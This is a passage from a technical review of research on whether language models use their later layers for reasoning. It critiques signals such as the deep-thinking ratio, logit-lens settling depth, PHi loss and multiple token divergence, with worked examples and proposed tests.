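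With only five points, r is also unstable, as a comparison of two rival signals shows. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability, so sorting responses from low to high perplexity gives the same order as sorting them from high to low log-probability. The five groups therefore contain the same responses and have the same accuracies. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation with accuracy is 0.616 for log-probability and −0.677 for low perplexity. The conversion changes only the spacing between the groups, but a few responses with extremely high perplexity can move one group's average far from the rest, and that group then largely determines r.

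Five pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values will give an r of at least 0.687, in either direction, about one time in five. But chance is unlikely to explain positive correlations in 30 of 32 settings, even though the settings share models and questions. The ratio probably tends to be higher in groups of more accurate responses, but how much higher, and why, are much less certain.

### Difficulty as a hidden cause

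Mixing easy and hard questions can hide a real benefit, but it can also create a correlation where there is none. Suppose a model answers two questions 100 times each. It gets the easy one right 90% of the time, and 80 of its 100 responses have a high ratio. It gets the hard one right 20% of the time, and only 20 responses have a high ratio. Within each question, the ratio has no connection with accuracy:

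| Question | Correct, high ratio | Correct, low ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both | 76 of 100 (76%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

When responses to different questions are pooled, those with a high ratio are right more than twice as often. But if a user had several answers to the same question, picking the one with the highest ratio would not improve their chance of getting a correct answer.

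Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for separating the two effects. The AUC compares correct and wrong responses in pairs, with ties counting as half. Some pairs come from the same question and others from different questions. If λ is the share of pairs from the same question, then

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions)

In the example, the 110 correct and 90 wrong responses make 9,900 pairs. Of these, 90 × 10 = 900 come from within the easy question and 20 × 80 = 1,600 from within the hard one, so λ = 2,500/9,900, or about 0.25. The AUC is 0.5 (chance) within questions and 0.78 between them, so the pooled AUC is 0.71, which looks like a useful signal. If a study uses only one response per question, λ is zero, and the pooled AUC includes no comparisons between attempts at the same question.

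Bulut found a much larger effect of this kind in real data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output answered each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. A probe that read activations from the first four tokens of each response predicted correctness with a pooled AUC of 0.849. When Bulut applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong responses, the AUC fell to 0.496. In a separate collection of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 responses, a predictor reached an AUC of 0.873 using only how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were right.

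Bulut did not test the deep-thinking ratio, and this objection applies to it only if Chen and colleagues ranked responses to all the questions in a benchmark together. Their description suggests that they did, since it says they divided the "sampled sequences" in each setting into five groups by ratio. If they instead ranked the 25 responses to each question separately, difficulty was the same in every group and cannot explain the result. Reporting the correlation within each question would show whether difficulty explains it. Their selection method, Think@n, already offers some evidence because it compares responses to the same question.

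### Length as a hidden cause

Difficulty could explain the positive correlation only if harder questions produced lower ratios. This could happen even if late settling is a sign that a token needed more thinking, as Chen and colleagues interpret it. Hard questions often lead to long responses, and long responses may have lower ratios if much of the extra text repeats earlier material. The repetitions of "13" settled progressively earlier, which suggests how repetition could lower the ratio.

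Chen and colleagues give an example from AIME 2025, a geometry problem about a rectangle inside two touching circles. GPT-OSS-120B produced a correct response of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%, and a wrong one of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%. Both placed the circles in the same coordinate system. The correct response then derived a simple relation between the rectangle's sides, while the wrong one reached an equation it could not factor and ended by giving 207 as a placeholder instead of the right answer, 293.

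The correct response has a higher ratio of late-settling tokens but fewer in total, about 710 compared with about 3,850 in the wrong response. If late settling indicates computation, the model did more than five times as much of this kind of computation when it produced the wrong answer. The correct response's higher ratio could reflect less repetition instead of more thinking per step.

The ratio falls when GPT-OSS-120B runs at higher effort, even though accuracy rises. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a similar effect, in which longer responses increase the ratio's denominator. They therefore warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings. The same may be true of two responses of different length from one model.

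Adjusting for response length can even reverse the sign of a correlation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) correlated problem difficulty with a measure of the path that activations follow during a response. For DeepSeek-R1-7B on Codeforces programming problems, the correlation was −0.741 before they adjusted for length and +0.479 afterwards. For the 14-billion-parameter version on mathematics problems, it went from −0.538 to nearly zero (−0.033). Their measure differs from the deep-thinking ratio, but the results show how much adjusting for length can matter. To control for length when using the ratio, one could compare responses of similar length to the same question, or calculate the ratio over the same number of opening tokens in each response, as Think@n does.

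### Which tokens settle late

If the ratio measures thinking about the answer, the tokens whose predictions settle late should be the ones that matter to the answer. Yauw and colleagues examined this in two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each model worked on 800 problems, 200 each in school mathematics, Python programming, Boolean logic and common sense.

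To find answer-relevant tokens, they estimated how strongly each token's last-layer vector was statistically related to a vector representing the correct answer. Using a standard outlier rule, they counted a token as a peak if its estimate exceeded the upper quartile for that response by more than 1.5 times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles.

Peaks made up 1–3% of the tokens, while late-settling tokens made up 46–76%. In the ten combinations of model and area that had enough peaks to analyse, 63–94% of the peaks settled late. Yauw and colleagues conclude that the answer-relevant tokens are largely a small subset of the late-settling ones, and that late settling is too common to identify them by itself.

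Late settling does little to narrow the search for peaks. Suppose that in a 1,000-token response with typical values, 600 tokens settle late and 20 are peaks, 17 of which settle late. Then 2.8% of the late-settling tokens are peaks, compared with 2% of all tokens.

The study also describes late settling as necessary for a token to be relevant, but the data don't support this, since up to 37% of the peaks settled early. When about half to three-quarters of all tokens settle late, a similar share of the peaks would do so by chance. The lowest share of peaks that settled late, 63% for the Llama model on programming, is within that range.

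The late-settling tokens were mostly spaces, punctuation and common words such as "the". This appears to contradict Chen and colleagues' example, in which common words often settled early. Frequency may explain part of the difference, because if most tokens settle late, the most common late-settling tokens will be much the same as the most common tokens overall. The models also differ, and Chen and colleagues' example is a single response.

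Differences in method probably also contribute to the high share of late-settling tokens. The two responses to the AIME geometry problem had ratios of 13.9% and 19.0%, far below 46–76%, although both teams set the threshold at 0.5 and the depth fraction at 0.85. The stricter rule used by Yauw and colleagues can only raise the ratio. Their software may have raised it further, because they calculated the divergence with SciPy, whose standard function returns the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms by default. If they used this output directly, their threshold corresponds to a divergence of 0.36 bits instead of 0.5.

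The evidence for the peaks is weaker than the evidence that many tokens settle late. When the models answered each mathematics problem three times, on average only 9–28% of the tokens that were peaks in any response were peaks in all three. The number of peaks also depended on a smoothing setting in the statistical estimate. For the smaller Qwen model on logic problems, one value of this setting produced no peaks, while another produced them in 60.5% of the problems.

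Yauw and colleagues did not correlate the ratio with accuracy, so their study neither confirms nor refutes the main result of Chen and colleagues. They also did not intervene in the models to test whether the tokens they identified influenced the answer. Skipping the last layers for late-settling tokens, and separately for an equal number of early-settling ones, would show which group the final answer depends on more.

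## What early and late layers contribute

The deep-thinking ratio is based on the assumption that predictions that settle late took more computation. Every token passes through all the layers, so late settling indicates extra thinking only if the last layers do something like reasoning. Much of the research on these layers suggests that they mainly adjust predictions, although in some experiments they determine the answer.

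### What each layer adds

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. They compared what each layer adds with the residual stream, the running vector that receives it. They measured relative size, which is the length of the addition divided by the length of the vector, and cosine similarity, which compares their directions on a scale from −1 to 1. If the vector is (4, 0), the additions (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) all have a relative size of 0.25, but their cosine similarities are 0, 1 and −1. Researchers interpret a cosine similarity near 0 as new information, a positive one as strengthening what is already there, and a negative one as removing it.

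In the Llama models, the relative size of each layer's contribution fell sharply near the middle of the network and stayed low until the last few layers. The Qwen 3 models showed a weaker pattern, and in the largest one (32 billion parameters), the late layers contributed more than the early ones. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found a related change in the older Qwen 2.5 family, where layers in the first half mostly removed information and later layers mostly strengthened it.

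Relative size measures how far a layer moves the vector, which can differ greatly from how much the layer changes the output. In the toy model that chooses between Rome and Paris, the vector (10, 0) gives each city a probability of 50%. Adding (0, 1), which has a relative size of only 0.1, raises Rome to 88%.

Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time. On school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B affected the prediction for the current token but had little effect on predictions for later tokens. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and does not produce intermediate results for later computation.

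The architecture explains part of this pattern. A layer's result can influence later tokens only through the layers above it. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so a result from layer 10 can influence later tokens in seventy more layers, while a result from layer 70 can do so in only ten. A late result can also affect later tokens by changing the written text, but the experiment rules this out by keeping the text fixed. These limits alone would produce a gradual decline with depth, but Csordás and colleagues found a stark difference between the first and second halves of the layers.

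Csordás and colleagues also tested whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors at each of the 48 layers of Qwen 2.5 14B from those at each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. If the larger model did something new in its extra layers, the smaller model's vectors should predict those layers poorly. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The researchers infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and a map can predict most of a vector while missing the small part that decides the answer.

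Refinement may still be useful. In the same team's comparison of 132 models, those with more layers scored higher on benchmarks, even after adjusting for layer width.

### Whether harder questions use later layers

If the late layers did further reasoning, questions that need more steps should depend on them more. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by e(ℓ), the effect of skipping layer ℓ:

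depth score = Σ ℓ × e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1)/10 = 2. With the effects in reverse order, it is 3. The researchers used 20 questions for each level of difficulty and found that the score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang likewise found little difference in layer use between everyday sentence completions, school mathematics and competition problems. Models trained to write long chains of thought also used about the same share of their layers as the models they were built from. This suggests that their better reasoning comes from writing more steps rather than doing more within each pass.

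Both studies averaged over many tokens in each answer, which could hide deeper computation at the few tokens that require it. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using short stories about families. Each story lists between two and ten relationships and ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", so the model has to work out "grandson" in a single token.

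In most of the smaller models, the logit lens began to show correct answers at the same layer for short and long stories. In the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Curth and colleagues describe this as limited evidence that models adapt their use of depth to the task.

They also changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original vector at a single layer and position to trace when the model passed that information on. In longer stories, it did so in earlier layers. Some of the additional work therefore began earlier rather than ending later, which a signal based on when a prediction settles cannot detect.

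Training also affects the result. Curth and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they updated all the parameters, the models solved longer stories in later layers, especially the larger models, but lost their general ability to produce language. When they updated only the attention blocks, the models kept that ability, but the logit lens showed them solving long and short stories at similar depths.

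*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) reports a clearer increase when models work as agents, using tools over several turns. In the first turn of a programming task, skipping the middle and deep layers of Qwen3-30B-Thinking had little effect on later predictions, but by the fourth turn the effect was much larger. However, the text grows with every turn, and one of the paper's measures takes the largest effect at any position, so longer texts have more chances to produce a high value. Comparing early and late turns with equally long texts would show whether the difficulty of the task matters by itself.

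### Frequent words and rare ones

The kind of word being predicted also affects when a prediction settles. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four models continuing Wikipedia passages. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of such text, but they accounted for more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B and about a third after the last layer. Around 80% of these early predictions later changed. Early predictions of rare words were less common, and nearly all of them changed.

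Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". In their account, a frequent word is the best guess when little context is available. But the result may reflect the lens as much as the model. If an early vector contains almost no information about the next word, a lens trained to match the final output does best by assigning each word a probability equal to its usual frequency. To check for bias, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained the second most common early prediction. This makes a simple training bias less likely, although the lens could still have learned a general preference for frequent words from the other tokens.

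Function words, such as "the" and "of", settled at much earlier layers than words that carry more meaning. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Position within an answer also mattered, because each token narrows the options for the next. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token fact, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

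Two further experiments checked these findings. In the first, the researchers took a vector from a run in which the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they inserted the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it beyond roughly the middle layer. This test uses no lens, so it is independent evidence that the vector contains the set of possible answers by that stage. It does not show how the model chooses among them.

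The second experiment stopped the model's computation at an intermediate layer and used the tuned lens's prediction as the output. At layer 10, this prediction matched the model's final one about twice as often for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This experiment adds less evidence than the first because it relies on the same lens as the original result.

A response full of rare words or symbols could therefore have a high deep-thinking ratio because of its vocabulary. If 5% of function words and 30% of all other tokens settle late, a response with 60% function words has a ratio of 15%, and one with 40% has a ratio of 20%. That difference is about as large as the one between the wrong and correct solutions to Chen and colleagues' geometry problem.

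The effect could also be reversed under the raw logit lens, which Chen and colleagues used. Gupta and colleagues found that this lens greatly underestimates the probability of frequent words in early layers, so these words may appear to settle later than they do. That could help explain why Yauw and colleagues found mostly spaces, punctuation and common words among their late-settling tokens. One could remove the influence of vocabulary by comparing the same token, such as "=", across correct and wrong responses.

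### Why readings differ between models

Settling depth also varies widely between models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured it in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and exceeded half in five of the six models. This difference does not show that gpt-oss-20B processes text more than twice as deeply as Llama-3.1-8B.

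The models wrote different text. Hu gave each nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films, and always selected the most probable next token. The prompts lacked the chat format that most of these models expect. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model not trained further after pretraining, fell into a loop in one run and produced 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048. A version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning produced 311. If repeated tokens settle early, as the repetitions of "13" did in Chen and colleagues' example, looping alone could lower a model's share.

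Models also differ in how early the logit lens can decode their vectors. In the family stories, Curth and colleagues found that relationship words became readable at markedly different depths across model families, earliest in Phi-4 and latest in Qwen2.5. They attribute this to training, since the architectures are similar. A high share of late-settling tokens may therefore show that a model keeps its intermediate results longer in a format the lens cannot decode.

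The definition of settling also matters. Hu counts a token as settled once the top prediction matches the final one and no longer changes, whereas Chen and colleagues' deep-thinking ratio uses the distance between whole distributions. Suppose two words have probabilities of 51% and 49% until the last layer reverses them. The token settles at the last layer by Hu's rule. It settles earlier by Chen and colleagues' rule because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.0003 bits.

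A fairer comparison would give every model the same text and use a separately trained lens for each. It would then compare each token's settling depth with the usual depth for that token in the same model. Even then, a higher value would mean only that the token had settled later than usual for that model.

### Rich middle layers and decisive late ones

Intermediate layers often contain more useful information than the last ones. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used vectors from different layers as summaries of texts in 32 tasks. Vectors from intermediate layers consistently worked better than those from the last layer. One plausible reason is that the last layer has to prepare the next token and may discard information it doesn't need for that. A model could therefore do much of the work of understanding a question in its middle layers without changing how late its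 predictions settle. However, how well a vector summarizes a text doesn't show whether the model's answer to a question about that text is well considered.

Late layers can still determine the answer. When Pythia-6.9B classified the sentiment of a text, the tuned lens favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, so a "negative" answer often became visible only there. Late changes could also make the answer worse in the family stories. With ten relationships, the logit lens showed Phi-4-Reasoning giving the correct answer in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers, but only 10% at the last layer, where the top prediction was often a blank line to be filled in. Curth and colleagues think the unfamiliar prompt format was partly responsible.

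*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2026) reports that models make better use of their depth when developers gradually insert new layers in the middle of the model during training, so late layers do not have to be weak. Late settling might therefore mean different things in two models with the same architecture but different training.

### Three explanations of late settling

A prediction can settle late for at least three reasons. The model may work out the answer only in its last layers (further reasoning). The answer may already be the leading candidate, and the last layers only change its probability (final adjustment). Or the vector may already contain the answer, but in a format that the raw logit lens cannot decode (a lens artefact).

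Final adjustment alone can produce a "deep-thinking token". Suppose the right word leads with a probability of 25%, the other 75% is spread over many words, and the last layers raise the right word to 100%. The divergence before this change is 0.55 bits, above Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, so the token counts as settling late even though the leading word never changed.

Skipping the remaining layers is not enough to separate all three explanations, because it gives the same result as the logit lens. The output would change to another word whether those layers were reasoning or translating a finished answer into the output format.

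The following tests would distinguish between the explanations in clear cases. Each examines the model at a layer shortly before the prediction appears to settle.

| Test | Further reasoning | Final adjustment | Lens artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the vector with the raw lens | Answer does not lead | Answer leads | Answer does not lead |
| Read it with a trained lens | Answer does not lead | Answer leads | Answer leads |
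| Replace an intermediate result in the vector | Final answer changes | Final answer stays the same | Final answer stays the same |
| Add a reasoning step to the question | Settles later | No consistent change | No consistent change |

The third test resembles the experiment in which researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in a question about how many legs an animal has. If making the same swap in the last layers still changes the answer, those layers are still using the animal to work out the number of legs. If it doesn't, the model has probably finished that step. This test is needed because a trained lens may show an answer too early.

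Some evidence supports each explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the raw lens as informative mainly in the final third of a network, which makes artefacts likely. *Darkness Visible* (2026) indicates their size in a 12-layer model. Between the tenth layer and the last, the share of tokens predicted correctly rose from 29.5% to 39.0% under the raw lens, but only from 34.9% to 39.0% under the tuned lens. More than half of the apparent late improvement disappeared with the tuned lens. The rest could be real, as in a sentence about the speed of light where "second" became the top prediction only at the last layer.

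Cui and Luo interpret their results as evidence of final adjustment. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the layers stopped redirecting the vector and began to strengthen it at about 40% of the network's depth. According to the logit lens, however, the prediction was still far from its final form until 92% to 94%. (In GLM-4.5-Air, the two points nearly coincided on programming tasks, at 74% and 70%.)

But another of their measurements doesn't fit this interpretation well. They compared the five most probable tokens at each layer with the final five, and the overlap in Qwen3-30B-Thinking did not exceed 30% until at least 94% of the depth. If the lens is accurate, the last layers do more than adjust the prediction, because they replace most of the leading candidates, though part of the gap is an artefact if the lens is inaccurate.

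The best evidence that late layers do further reasoning comes from the longer family stories, whose answers appeared in later layers in some of the larger models. Curth and colleagues used the raw lens for this result, so it would be more convincing if repeated with a trained lens. The first token in facts such as "New York City" also appears late, and this result does not depend on the raw lens. It is consistent with further reasoning, but it could equally reflect slow retrieval from memory.

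The deep-thinking ratio counts all three kinds of late settling the same way. Chen and colleagues could recalculate it for the same responses with a tuned lens, which would remove many of the artefacts. If the correlation with accuracy then disappeared, it probably came from the way the raw lens decodes different kinds of text. If the correlation remained, replacing intermediate results at the late-settling tokens would show whether the model was still computing its answer.

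## Computation that a shallow predictor cannot reproduce

Some depth signals compare the whole model with a much smaller predictor. If a single layer can reproduce what the full model computes, the other layers added little; otherwise, they probably did something that a shortcut could not replace. The comparison doesn't use the logit lens, so it avoids the artefacts that complicate the deep-thinking ratio. Two such signals are PHi loss, which compares hidden states (the vectors inside the model), and multiple token divergence, which compares next-token predictions. Both tend to be slightly higher on harder mathematics problems. But in the published experiments, correct answers had higher PHi loss and lower divergence than wrong ones.

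Both signals come from research on artificial curiosity, which aims to measure what is worth learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, class both signals as measures of information gain, which drops to zero when there is nothing left to learn. They add that interestingness depends on the observer as well as the material. The same text can therefore produce a high value in one model and a low value in another that has memorised it.

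### The PHi layer

*Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) introduced PHi loss, whose name stands for "prediction of hidden states". The method inserts an extra layer between the lower and upper layers of a model. For each token t, this PHi layer works in four steps:

1. An encoder converts the hidden state h(t) from the lower layers into a probability distribution q over a new vector z(t). This distribution is called the posterior.
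2. The system draws z(t) from q, and a decoder turns it back into an approximate hidden state. The upper layers receive only this reconstruction, so the PHi layer acts as a bottleneck.
3. A small predictor, consisting of one transformer layer, predicts z(t) from the z vectors of earlier tokens. Its prediction is another distribution, p, called the prior.
4. The PHi loss is the KL divergence between the two:

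PHi loss(t) = KL( q(z(t) given h(t)) ‖ p(z(t) given z(1), …, z(t−1)) )

The value for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

Suppose z is a single number, and both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The KL divergence is then half the squared distance between their means. If the prior is centred on 0 and the posterior on 0.1, the loss is 0.005 nats, so the token added almost no new information. If the posterior is centred on 2, the loss is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits.

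Training minimises the sum of the PHi loss and the negative log-likelihood of the next token. The PHi loss rewards the encoder for leaving out anything unpredictable, while the negative log-likelihood rewards it for keeping whatever helps to predict the text. The encoder therefore keeps new information only if it is useful later. Random digits should have a low PHi loss because each digit is new but doesn't help to predict the next one.

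Researchers can train a PHi layer together with a new model or add it to a finished one. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model with 28 layers, placing the PHi layer early made the model's predictions much worse and the PHi loss very low, probably because the encoder had stopped passing on information. The researchers therefore concentrated on positions after layers 18 to 24, where the loss was higher for unfamiliar fiction and private program code than for multiplication tables, software licences and shuffled words. This difference is weak evidence on its own, since they chose these positions partly because it appeared there. Their later mathematics experiments used the same positions and are a fairer test.

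### Multiple token divergence

A PHi layer needs extra training and can disrupt the model it measures. *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, proposed a simpler signal that leaves the model unchanged. Some models already include a small module that predicts one token further ahead than the main model does. Developers add it mainly to improve training and to speed up generation by having it draft tokens for the full model to check.

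To predict the token after position t, the module receives the full model's final vector from position t−1 and, in most versions, the embedding of token t. It doesn't receive the vector that the full model computes at position t. The divergence compares the two resulting predictions, summing over every token w in the vocabulary:

divergence(t) = KL(full ‖ small) = Σ full(w) × log( full(w) / small(w) )

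Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and the full model gives "Rome" 90% and "Paris" 10%. The divergence then depends on the small predictor as follows:

| Small predictor's "Rome" | Small predictor's "Paris" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 0.02 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 2.54 bits |

If both predictors give each of two words 50%, the divergence is zero, although the negative log-likelihood of either word is one bit. The signal therefore doesn't register uncertainty that the full model can't reduce any better than the small one, or errors that both make. *JuDi* (2026), a paper on speeding up generation with small draft models, points out that agreement shows only that the draft model reproduces the larger one, including its mistakes.

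PHi loss can be low when divergence is high for the same computation, and vice versa. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a model trained on two kinds of text, one made of random tokens and the other of a single repeated token. Identifying the kind takes one bit of information, so the PHi loss is low. But the prediction changes from an even spread to certainty, which in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce a divergence of 15 bits. The opposite can happen if a model settles on a method while reading a question. Its hidden state changes, but its next-word prediction may not, so only PHi loss would reflect the change.

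### Why the small predictor needs the latest token

For example, in a language where "A" is always followed by "a" and "B" by "b", and both capitals are equally common, the full model gives "a" a probability of 100% after "A". A small predictor without access to the latest token has no information about which capital came up, so its best prediction is 50% each for "a" and "b". The divergence is one bit, even though the task requires only a simple lookup. With access to the latest token, the small predictor can apply the same rule, and the divergence falls to zero.

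*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) splits such gaps into information missing from a predictor's input and poor use of the information it has. If the small predictor in this example always gave "a" 60% and "b" 40%, its average divergence would be 1.03 bits, with 1 bit from missing information and 0.03 from poor use. Access to the latest token removes most of the gap due to missing information, since the small predictor then has some form of every token in the text. The remaining gap mainly reflects computation that one layer can't do, which is what the signal is supposed to measure.

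### Tests on artificial languages

To check the signals, both teams needed tasks in which they knew how much a model had to work out, so they used artificial languages generated by probabilistic finite automata. Each automaton is a set of states connected by arrows, and each arrow is labelled with a token. To generate a string, a program starts at a random state, follows a random arrow, outputs its token, and repeats from the new state. Given 10 to 20 strings from an unfamiliar automaton, a model can predict the next token well only by inferring the arrows.

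The complexity of a language is the number of bits needed to write down its automaton. With n states, m arrows, and v tokens chosen from a vocabulary of V, this is

C = log₂(V choose v) + m × (2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

The first term specifies which tokens the language uses, and the second gives the start, end and label of every arrow. If V is 18, an automaton with 4 states, 8 arrows and 4 tokens takes about 60 bits. One with 8 states, 24 arrows and 8 tokens takes about 231 bits.

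The teams trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on a mixture of tasks, with these results:

| Task | What the model has to work out | Negative log-likelihood | PHi loss | Divergence (with latest token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised sequences | Which sequence it is | Low | Low | Low |
| Memorised languages | Which of ten languages it is | Low | Low | Low |
| Random tokens | Nothing | Highest | Low | Low |
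| Random strings that appear twice | Where the copy is | High, then low | Raised | Low |
| New language | The whole automaton | Intermediate | Highest | High |

Both depth signals single out the new language, but negative log-likelihood doesn't. The PHi paper acknowledges that copying is a weakness of PHi loss. To repeat a random string, the model has to carry it through the bottleneck, which raises the loss although the task is trivial. Divergence's weakness is that it was also high for memorised languages when the latest token was withheld, even though the model needs only 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) to identify the language.

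The teams then tested whether the signals rise with the complexity of a new language. More complex languages are also less predictable, so both teams controlled for negative log-likelihood. The partial correlation with complexity was 0.37 for PHi loss in the PHi paper and 0.524 for divergence in the later one. Without access to the latest token, the correlation for divergence was negative.

The figures of 0.37 and 0.524 come from different training conditions. The PHi team placed its layer after layer 6 and trained only on new languages for this test, while Herrmann and colleagues placed theirs after layer 10 and trained on all five tasks. When Herrmann and colleagues trained new PHi models under their own conditions, divergence with the latest token still had the strongest correlation. They argued that access to the latest token should improve PHi loss too, but it didn't help PHi loss separate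 the trivial tasks from the new languages, and it removed the clear relationship between PHi loss and complexity for individual tokens.

These experiments show that the signals track how much new structure a model has to infer from its input. This differs from serial depth, because an automaton with more arrows takes more bits to describe, but using it does not necessarily take a longer chain of steps. Neither paper varied the number of dependent steps while keeping the amount of information constant.

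### Harder mathematics problems

The next test was on MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded from level 1 (easy) to level 5 (hard), with worked solutions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the partial correlation between PHi loss and difficulty was only 0.079. Herrmann and colleagues measured divergence in MiMo-7B, a Xiaomi model with a built-in small predictor, and found a correlation with difficulty of 0.179, or 0.162 after accounting for negative log-likelihood. They also trained small predictors for Mistral 7B, which has no built-in one, and got partial correlations of 0.094 to 0.109. When the models wrote their own solutions, the values were 0.199 for MiMo and at most 0.05 for Mistral.

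These relationships are statistically reliable but weak. A correlation of 0.179 means that difficulty accounts for about 3% of the variation in divergence, so a user could not rely on divergence to judge whether a particular problem was hard.

Negative log-likelihood moved in the opposite direction. Its correlation with difficulty for MiMo was −0.249, so solutions to harder problems were more predictable per token, possibly because they are longer and repeat more of their own expressions. The rise in divergence therefore doesn't just reflect greater surprise. MiMo's divergence was also higher for harder problems throughout the response, from the first tokens to the last. However, harder problems may contain more unusual notation, which a small predictor would predict poorly even if the full model needed little computation for it. Comparing the divergence at the same symbols in easy and hard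 solutions would test this.

### Opposite results for correct answers

To test whether the signals track correctness, both teams had a model answer each problem several times and randomly paired correct responses with wrong ones to the same problem. They used a fixed rule to choose one response from each pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because the paired responses answer the same problem, difficulty can't explain the results, though it might explain those for the deep-thinking ratio.

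For divergence, the better rule was to choose the response with the lower value:

| Model and problems | Lower negative log-likelihood | Lower divergence | Both lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, MATH | 73.3% | 67.1% | 80.4% |
| MiMo-7B, GSM-8k | 72.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 59.1% | 57.2% | 63.0% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM-8k | 64.9% | 59.2% | 69.9% |

GSM-8k is a set of school mathematics problems. The Mistral figures are for the smallest of three predictors. One figure caption in *Multiple Token Divergence* describes correct responses as having higher divergence. This must be a slip, since the paper's abstract, main text and selection rates all show the opposite.

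Negative log-likelihood, which needs no second predictor, did better than divergence in every row. The last column covers only pairs in which the two rules choose the same response. Based on the percentages, this happens in about two-thirds of the pairs for MiMo on MATH. When the rules disagree, the response with the lower negative log-likelihood is right about 59% of the time, and the one with the lower divergence is right about 41% of the time.

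Herrmann and colleagues take the higher rate in the last column as evidence that divergence adds information. This doesn't follow, because the two signals are correlated (r = 0.255 for MiMo). They will tend to agree when one response has a much lower negative log-likelihood than the other, and those pairs are probably easier to judge anyway. A better test would compare pairs with equally large differences in negative log-likelihood and see whether divergence still helps.

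PHi loss gave the opposite result. In Llama 3.2 3B, the response with the higher PHi loss was correct significantly more often than chance on both GSM-8k and MATH. The PHi paper plots the success rates for each position of the PHi layer but doesn't give the numbers. For comparison, choosing the response with the lower negative log-likelihood was right 71% of the time on GSM-8k and only about 52% on MATH. The result for PHi loss is surprising because PHi loss generally rises with negative log-likelihood, so correct answers on GSM-8k would be expected to have a lower PHi loss. The result for divergence is less surprising because divergence also rises with negative log-likelihood, which may explain part of its success.

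The PHi paper also examines "counterintuitive" pairs, in which the correct response has the higher negative log-likelihood. The correct response still tended to have the higher PHi loss, but this is partly due to how the pairs were selected. Suppose that in 60% of all pairs, the response with the higher negative log-likelihood also has the higher PHi loss, whichever one is correct. Choosing the response with the higher PHi loss would then be right in 60% of the counterintuitive pairs, even if PHi loss had no connection with correctness.

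### Do some models oversimplify and others overcomplicate?

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the conflict comes from differences between models. If a model tends to oversimplify, the response that took more computation is more likely to have avoided a tempting shortcut. If it tends to overcomplicate, the more straightforward response is more likely to be right.

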